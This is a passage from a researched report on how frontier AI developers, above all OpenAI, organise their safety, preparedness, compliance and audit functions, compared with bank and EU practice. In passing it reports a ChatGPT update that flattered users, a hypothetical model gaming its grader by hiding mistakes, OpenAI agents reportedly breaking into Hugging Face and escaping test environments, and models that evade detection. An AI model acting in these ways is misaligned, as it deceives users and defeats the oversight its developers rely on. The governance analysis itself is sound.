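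Facebook is a better-documented case of political interests affecting enforcement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that staff had concluded that a politician from India's ruling party should lose his account over hate speech. The company's top policy executive in India, whose job included lobbying the government, opposed the ban and told staff that punishing the party's politicians would hurt Facebook's business there. Facebook said the executive's objection was not the only factor, and it banned the politician a few weeks after the article appeared. When a company combines enforcement with government relations, a person who needs a government's goodwill has a say in whether to punish its members.

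Growth can also outweigh a warning about the product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users. The company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because formal evaluations and user trials looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update and called releasing it the wrong decision. This evidence is stronger than most because the company itself described how it had discounted the testers.

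The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It also alleges that OpenAI moved the original launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. Florida's attorney general said at a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

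Much of the complaint's account of OpenAI's internal decisions comes from press reports. The paragraph about Altman overruling staff cites only a 2024 article, in which an employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That remark supports the claim that OpenAI rushed, but not the claim that Altman personally refused a request for more time. OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

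Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it weakened safeguards to put revenue first, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Texas, which also sued, claims the company put market dominance ahead of users' safety. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). In answer to Texas, OpenAI said it had worked with experts to reduce risks and wanted rules that covered the whole industry. In these replies, OpenAI defended its product but left the courts to settle the allegations about who decided what.

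American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, so no executive may lawfully overrule staff who want to report it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Such a requirement would be harder to write, because an abuse image is illegal whoever has it, while a violent message may be a threat or part of a short story. If the law penalized companies only for failing to report, they would have good reason to send the police many messages that aren't threats.

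## Safety teams at frontier AI developers

Safety teams at frontier developers study the model itself, often months before its public release, and look for ways it could help cause a catastrophe. Trust and safety staff, by contrast, deal mainly with people who abuse a product. Safety teams need the same kinds of researchers and the same scarce computing power as the colleagues who build the models, so companies tend to put them in or near the research division. Their managers there may also be the people who least want bad news about a model.

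### What the teams do

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend, and to detect when it does something else. This is difficult partly because people may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied a stand-in for this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They used a small, old model to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes, and found that GPT-4 outperformed the smaller model.

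They compared the result with GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 closed nearly 80% of the gap between the teacher's score and that higher score, using a training method that let it keep confident answers that conflicted with the labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is closer to how companies train their products, a plainer method closed only about 10%. This kind of experiment involves training large models many times, so an alignment team can do little without computing time.

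Capability testers find out whether a model could help someone do serious damage. They might describe a failed laboratory procedure and ask the model what went wrong, or put it in a practice computer network and see whether it can break into the other machines. A refusal would hide what the model can do, so they may use a version that researchers have trained not to refuse. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level in any of them. A short test can reveal a dangerous ability, but testers need much more time to gather good evidence that a model lacks one.

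Safeguards engineers reduce the risks that the testers find. They train the model to refuse certain requests, build software that blocks dangerous answers, and monitor the model for misbehaviour. Some of this work overlaps with trust and safety, so Anthropic gives much of it to its Safeguards team.

OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee, gave that figure in court in the spring of 2026, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry in a live blog about the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter listed teams for safety systems (guardrails and evaluations), preparedness, alignment and model policy, and others that focus on investigations. The figure therefore seems to include some trust and safety staff, so fewer people probably study catastrophic risk.

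### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic splits its safety researchers between at least two executives. When Jan Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new alignment team, TechCrunch reported that he would work under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Later that year, Kaplan also became the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework. In March 2026, Anthropic put its Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, in the new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. The institute also includes teams that study how AI affects society and the economy. Other teams at Anthropic also test its models before release.

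Three leaders of Google DeepMind's safety work described its structure in August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Anca Dragan ran an organisation for AI safety and alignment. One of its groups handled safety training for the Gemini models that Google was then releasing, while another studied longer-term alignment and tested for dangerous capabilities. Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, was the executive sponsor. A sponsor can speak up for a team without setting its budget, so his role doesn't show who managed Dragan. The description is also more than two years old.

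Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and press reports in February 2026 identified Summer Yue as director of alignment there. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which is older than the division, describes who takes part in risk assessment but doesn't name a head of safety or give a reporting line for one.

xAI announced in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that it intended to appoint risk owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework did not name these people or their managers. In February 2026, the month SpaceX bought xAI, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job there, and that Tesla and SpaceX had no large safety departments either. Car and rocket companies do, however, have outside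 regulators who can ground a rocket or order a recall, so engineers there are not the only people looking for faults.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to July 2026

OpenAI has changed its safety arrangements more often and more publicly than the others. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed the risks of the most capable models, and Superalignment studied how to control AI that surpasses people.

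**Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024.** OpenAI started this team on unusually good terms. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Leike, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Both leaders left within hours of each other in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI then dissolved the team.

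Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sources later told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20%. OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its wider research to meet its safety goals. Kolter testified two years later that other teams were doing some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

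If Kahn's sources were right, Superalignment was in much the same position as the head of testing in the hypothetical hiring case. It had a public duty and a four-year deadline, but someone else decided each week who could use the computers.

**AGI Readiness (until October 2024).** Miles Brundage's team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. When Brundage resigned, he announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams. Its economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. Another safety employee, Rosie Campbell, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded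 two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

Sam Altman created OpenAI's **Mission Alignment** team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TechCrunch put the number of employees at six or seven and reported OpenAI's explanation that this was a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. Achiam announced in July that he was leaving.

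The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was probably less important than The Next Web makes it sound by describing the team as Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment's seven members promoted the company's mission and could not have replaced a large technical research programme. Their move to other teams shows little about how much alignment research OpenAI was doing.

Until spring 2026, Sam Altman oversaw OpenAI's safety and security teams directly. He then handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of reporting by The Information. Altman told staff that he would instead concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. This change attracted less attention than the end of Superalignment,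 but it may have mattered more, because a head of safety who objected to a research decision now had to raise it with the executive in charge of research.

**Under a vice president of research and safety, July 2026.** WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that brought safety and research closer together. Chen told staff that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A tester who thought a model too dangerous would therefore have to convince at least three managers before the concern reached Altman through the ordinary chain.

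OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, who came from alignment work. But her new title made her responsible for the progress of research as well as for its safety.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI's Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader even before 2026. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said at the time that several teams already shared the preparedness work and that it had unified safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired that committee, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

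In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Fortune, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro took the job in early 2026. The company still had a head of preparedness when Heidecke's departure became public in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

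The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI had reportedly called this part of a "streamlining process" before its planned stock market listing. The company denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin compared the two accounts in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

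Both sides agree that OpenAI has separate leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and that all three report to Jain, whom the company by then called its head of safety. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. That would depend on whether the leads share staff and a budget and jointly assess each model, and OpenAI's brief statement didn't address any of these points.

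Constantin concluded that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI could fairly reply that Jain, to whom all three leads report, has one. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, while a head of preparedness could work full-time on catastrophic risk. The difference would matter most for risks that span more than one lead's area. For example, a model might be fairly good at both breaking into computers and running AI experiments, but below the threshold in each. The two leads could each correctly report that it had passed, but someone would still need to ask what it could do with both skills together.

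### October 2026

OpenAI's safety teams lost more people in the autumn, including the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom the company fired. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Korbak wrote that he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, who no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. By his account, the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement and reports that Balesni heard a similar complaint about talking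 too much to outside safety organisations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and promised to proceed with embedding outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They did not describe the breach, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the researchers were fired for a real leak or on a pretext.

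Either account shows how much a safety researcher depends on the reporting line. The head of safety, who answers to a research executive, told Korbak he had lost the company's trust, and research leaders defended the decision in public. A separate safety division could have fired the same three people, so under either structure researchers in this position need someone outside their reporting line to review the decision. The three seem to have agreed, since they addressed their letter to the board and its safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body.

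David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time. He had worked on safety transparency, including the documents that describe the risks of new models, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that going from launch to launch left OpenAI too little room for care, and that AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises the essay and reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

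### Why OpenAI put safety inside research

Chen gave the company's reasons in the July memo. "The demands on safety continue to increase," Chen wrote, because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them much more often, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. Chen told WIRED in a statement that safety should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

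Earlier involvement could help. Suppose an alignment researcher finds, halfway through training, that a model has learned to hide its mistakes because the automatic grader rewards answers that look complete. The researcher can ask a colleague to fix the grader and run that part of the training again. If a separate team finds the same fault a week before launch, the company can delay the release or add a filter that catches some cases. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were in the separate team's position and often complained about it.

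Researchers inside the division also hear about new training methods before anyone writes them down, and they are more likely to get computing time when their own manager allocates it. They may have more credibility with model developers if they do similar work.

### Why critics want more distance

According to The Next Web, critics worry that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. A research executive has to deliver better models, often before a competitor does. When a test shows that a model may be dangerous, the same executive has to decide how seriously to take the result. Most test results are somewhat ambiguous, and a manager with a deadline can sincerely find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

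The structure also affects who hears about a disagreement. If the heads of safety and research are equals and cannot agree, they have to take the dispute to the chief executive. Under a vice president of research and safety, the dispute can end with that vice president. Chen might never hear of it, and Altman is even less likely to. Many disputes should end that way, because a chief executive can't settle every argument about a test. The problem is that the vice president who chooses which ones to pass on is also responsible for the research.

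aidatumpoint objects more simply that the new boss of the safety function does not report to safety. That can't be decisive, since every safety team eventually reports to someone with other goals. The critics' case is stronger when it concerns how many levels a warning must pass through, and whether all of them belong to research.

### What the record supports

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a poor example for either side. The chief scientist co-led it, so it was already about as close to the top of research as a team could be, though people often remember it as an independent safety team that the company absorbed. That position did not secure the team's computing power, if Kahn's sources are right, and it did not protect the team when its two leaders left.

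The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 complicates the case for separate safety teams. OpenAI then had a Preparedness team with its own head, but staff had only nine days to test the model, according to people who spoke to Fortune. Florida's complaint alleges a similar period of one week. A separate team could apparently be as short of time as an embedded one, because someone else chose the launch date.

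The Hugging Face attack is a weak test of the merger under Glaese because it came in the same month, when safety had reported to Chen for only a few months. But it suggests that reorganising has drawbacks of its own. Axios cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the company discovered that those models had escaped their test environments.

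The best evidence for OpenAI's side came later. By early October, according to The News International, OpenAI had cancelled its latest model because testing found safety problems, and had stopped training its most advanced models. A company whose research division controls its safety teams evidently can stop, even at considerable expense. But OpenAI stopped after a public attack on another company and an outside investigation. The evidence would be stronger if the safety teams had persuaded their managers without such pressure, and the report doesn't identify who requested or approved the pause.

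Robinson and Chen also agree that releases had become very frequent. Chen's response was to coordinate better, while Robinson wanted more care. Merging the teams may well save time they used to spend on meetings and handovers, but it can't make a three-week test fit into nine days, and Chen did not promise the testers a minimum amount of time in any published remarks.

On this record, a safety team's power to get computing time and delay a launch seems to matter more than its place on the organisation chart. Its place still matters somewhat, probably in different ways for each kind of work. Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers have to change the model or the product, so they have good reason to sit with the people who build it. Capability testers mainly produce judgments, which may be unwelcome. They need early access to the model, but a company can give them that without having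 them report to the head of research. Anthropic's Red Team is a partial example, though no public evidence shows that its position has changed a decision about a model.

### How this compares with the EU code

The EU code's separation rule puts research and risk monitoring under different executives. At OpenAI, which signed the code, Glaese and Chen both run research and oversee safety teams. This doesn't show that OpenAI has broken the code.

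The rule describes just one of the accepted ways to comply, and OpenAI may already follow it. The company may have given the monitoring role to an executive outside research, such as a senior lawyer or risk officer, without moving the testers. Research executives own risks under the code's arrangement, so it is natural for them to have safety researchers on their staff.

If the people who run the tests all report to research, a monitoring executive of this kind would still see only the results that research passes on. Arndorfer and Minto found the same weakness in banks. The executive would need either the right to see raw results and order further tests, or a few testers of their own.

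The same questions apply to other developers. If Kaplan is still both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic, another signatory, would have to explain how holding both roles complies with the rule or why its own arrangement is adequate. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule, and Meta did not sign at all.

The AI Office can find out who holds the monitoring role at OpenAI or Anthropic from the frameworks the companies send it. Outsiders have to infer this from memos, job titles and court testimony.

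## Compliance, risk management and internal audit

Frontier safety teams are only a few years old, but companies have employed compliance officers, risk managers and internal auditors for decades. Outsiders often confuse these three roles because they all involve checking other people's work. Compliance officers check whether the company is following the rules. Risk managers assess how much harm could still happen and whether the company should accept that risk. Internal auditors check whether compliance and risk management work well enough for the board to rely on them.

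### Three checks on one model

Suppose the invented software company builds a new version of its hiring model, and this time the testing team finishes its work.

A compliance officer starts with a list of duties. Under the AI Act, the company needs written testing procedures, and employers must be able to override the model's rankings. The officer checks that the procedures exist, that the testers followed them and that the instructions explain how to override a ranking. The officer also asks a lawyer whether the test results suggest unlawful discrimination, and the lawyer thinks the model is probably legal.

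A risk manager reads the same results and notices that the model still gives applicants over fifty slightly lower scores for warehouse jobs. The company expects 200 employers to each screen 1,000 warehouse applicants a year, about 15% of them over fifty. If the lower scores push one in ten of those older applicants below the employers' cut-off, 3,000 people a year will lose an interview. The risk manager might recommend that the company fix the model or stop selling it for warehouse jobs. If the product manager wants to go ahead anyway, the risk manager can ask for a signature accepting the remaining risk.

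An internal auditor might review the launch process rather than this model. The auditor picks twelve recent launches and checks whether the testers finished before each launch, whether the risk manager saw the full results, and whether someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk did so. If the testers ran out of time on five, the auditor tells the board's audit committee that the process is unreliable, even if nobody has complained about any of the products.

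Compliance, risk management and internal audit can reasonably reach different conclusions. A missing signature breaks a rule but may hurt nobody. A model that satisfies every rule may still be too dangerous to sell, especially if lawmakers wrote the rules before anyone had seen such a model. A clean compliance record is therefore weak evidence that the remaining risk is small.

### Effective challenge in banks

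Banks have the most experience of checking models in this way. They use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose, so a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve called the guidance SR 11-7.

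Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentive if their bonus grows with the number of models approved, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore a serious fault they find. The head of testing in the original hiring case lacked influence in this way.

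On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, and reviewers should still have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed.

Much of the practical work is validation, which means evaluating whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. For a lending model, validators check whether its design and data make sense, then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. The bank also keeps monitoring the model, since one that worked in a strong economy may fail in a recession. Internal auditors judge whether the bank's validation and other practices are rigorous, generally without repeating the work themselves. The IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management* gives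 them a key role in assessing the bank's whole system for managing model risk.

The new guidance puts little pressure on banks to do any of this. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They allow a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, but expect it to tell the people concerned about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. The product manager in the hiring case would have welcomed that exception, though it would at least have meant telling customers that the test was unfinished.

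According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is partly right, because a separate team can do a careless review. But reviewers' position in the bank affects their incentives, and the regulators themselves warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. They based the guidance on supervisory experience and industry comments, and gave no figures on how often validation had prevented a loss.

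The most important part of the guidance for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic systems. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to a chatbot that explains the loans to them or an agent that processes their paperwork. The regulators left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management practices to choose suitable controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

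AI companies have good reasons to adapt banks' methods for managing model risk before using them. Validators can eventually count a lending model's mistakes because borrowers either repay their loans or don't, but a long conversation with a chatbot seldom has such a clear outcome. It is also hard to judge whether a language model's design is sound when nobody can fully explain its answers. Effective challenge should transfer more easily because it concerns the reviewers and their position in the company, but AI companies would have to apply it to a wider range of harm. The bank guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which doesn't adequately describe the harm when a model helps someone make a weapon.

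### An independent compliance function in EU law

The American regulators leave each bank to design its own structure. The EU is much more specific about the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 41 of its Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each of these companies to set up a compliance function independent of its operations. The function can have one or more officers, but it must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body.

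The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about breaches of the Act or systemic risks. Under the Act, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The company must give regulators the head's name and contact details, and it cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

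Under these rules, if the head of compliance warns that a new video feed is harming teenagers, the vice-president in charge of the feed cannot fire the head or become the head's boss. The protection against removal covers only the head, so the job of a more junior compliance officer who raised the same concern could still depend on an ordinary manager. The protection is also less useful if the management body itself dislikes the warning. Article 41 mentions that body's "supervisory and managerial functions" together, so the head may report to people who run the business as well as people who supervise it.

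The compliance function also does risk management. Its officers must ensure that the company identifies systemic risks, reports on them properly and takes reasonable measures against them. They also organise the company's independent audit, although the auditors may examine the officers' own work. Article 41 does not give them the power to stop a feature. The management body must approve the company's risk policies at least once a year, take an active part in risk decisions and provide adequate resources.

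Training a frontier model does not by itself bring a company under Article 41. The executive who monitors risk under the EU's code for general-purpose AI has a similar job, but Commitment 8 of the code has no equivalent rule on removal.

### The frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators

Frontier developers have begun to publish compliance documents alongside their older safety policies. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks, while the new document would show how the company meets particular legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework required by the EU code.

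OpenAI assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities and boards. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". Regulators can use this to identify which company to pursue, but an employee with a worrying test result needs to know which person to call.

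The document names the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, mainly as people who may propose changes to it. The Safety Advisory Group and "executive leadership" may also propose changes. The legal function runs the process and determines which updates OpenAI needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

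Owning a risk involves much more than having the right to propose changes to a document. Under the EU code's preferred arrangement, executives such as the heads of research and product would own the risks. OpenAI's list includes these executives only if they count as executive leadership, and it doesn't include a head of internal audit. The company may have assigned these roles in the unredacted framework it has to give the AI Office, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs releases.

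The list also went out of date quickly, because departures and a reorganisation at OpenAI that summer affected the heads of safety systems and preparedness, as well as the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI can reassign such duties whenever it likes, but an outsider relying on the May document would have struggled to work out who held them.

Lawyers are a sensible choice to manage a document written to satisfy the law, but they are less suited to judging whether its thresholds are right. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how much they could contribute to severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A model in the second of these tiers can reliably evade detection by several testing methods. A compliance officer can confirm that staff ran the right tests for that tier, but someone with technical knowledge has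 to decide whether those tests would catch a model that evades them.

OpenAI promises continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it will write a plan to fix the problem. These are sensible compliance measures, but the framework does not specify who carries out the yearly assessment. If the lawyers who manage the framework also judged whether it was adequate, the board would not get independent assurance.

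Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026. According to the company's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI. It also explains how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. The announcement does not identify the officers in charge of these areas. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

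Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework that California law requires could weaken the people who do the checking. The state's penalties apply to the required framework, so a company that describes a safety officer's powers only in its voluntary policy can probably reduce those powers with much less legal risk.

When it endorsed the California bill, Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar voluntary policies. Meta's framework does not name a head of safety, and xAI's does not name any risk owners.

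### The case for internal audit

Even with these documents, outside directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company's risks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors who report directly to the board would help. A head of audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

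Schuett wants auditors to look for weaknesses in how a developer tests its models. The developer may never have tested for some dangerous ability, or the results may not predict how the model behaves outside the laboratory. The people who built the model may also play down a bad result, perhaps without realising it. Auditors could question how the company chose its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. They could also test the company's defences against cyberattacks.

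Auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett worries that developers may follow their frameworks only superficially. To find out, auditors would have to interview staff and read internal records as well as the published policy.

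Auditors could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the case to the board without going through the research lead, and could keep dangerous technical details inside the company. Schuett acknowledges this is not a typical job for auditors. An auditor could also have reviewed the evidence before OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

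Schuett also discusses the removal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's directors in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned. Schuett treats the episode as a warning about how little a board may know, but doubts that anyone can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

Schuett notes that the proposal has drawbacks, since auditors take up senior researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that correcting them might have taken further weeks or months. A developer might accept these drawbacks more readily if it considers how much rushing can cost. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot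 made mistakes in a public demonstration.

Few people understand both AI and auditing. Internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, and nobody has an established method for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

Senior managers may also capture the auditors by informally influencing people who are independent on paper. This seems more serious than the delays, because a captured auditor gives the board false confidence. The shortage of expertise makes the problem worse, since an auditor who needs the head of research to explain every test result will find it hard to conclude that the head of research has misread one. Schuett recommends also using outside auditors and thinks governments will eventually have to regulate frontier developers, perhaps by requiring internal audit.

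In 2024, Schuett still found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found that outside experts were testing particular models and certifying security. But they saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about company-wide governance or about whether developers followed their safety frameworks.

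Gomez and colleagues compare three things auditors could examine. Tests of the model itself give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay useful for longer. Audits of governance, including who can approve or override a decision, are the cheapest and stay useful the longest, but they can miss failures in practice. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents in 2017, but attackers exploited known weaknesses it had not repaired.

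Timing audits is also difficult. Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. They recommend keeping annual audits for governance and other slow-changing areas, and using rapid reviews after an incident or an unexpected change. A rapid review gives only limited assurance and takes six to eight weeks, which could still be about half the time between two releases.

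Auditors need sensitive information, which companies are reluctant to give outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The internal staff can inspect the most secret material and give the specialists checked answers to work from. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk worked somewhat like this, since METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than on the underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but the specialists' conclusions then depend on the honesty and skill of the people who answer their questions.

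### The teams promised to the White House

The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to set up internal teams by 31 December 2026. At the start of December, there was little public evidence of these teams beyond the promise. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines agreed on 3 December but not any team's members, budget or manager.

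There may not be many details in January either, because in the statement quoted by Reuters, the White House asked the companies to form the teams but did not ask them to announce who is on them.

Companies are likely to staff internal audit at least partly with people they already employ. Gomez and colleagues note that an internal audit team takes longer to build than an outsourced one, and some existing staff already do similar work. Anthropic, for example, set up an Alignment Stress-Testing team to show how its methods for controlling its models could fail, and Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill might run similar tests. Researchers like these would know where to look for problems, but some of them may have helped design the controls they would be checking. Gomez and colleagues warn that this compromises an auditor's independence unless the company first imposes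 a cooling-off period, which the deadline leaves little time for.

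## Who is hired: researchers, specialists and policy analysts

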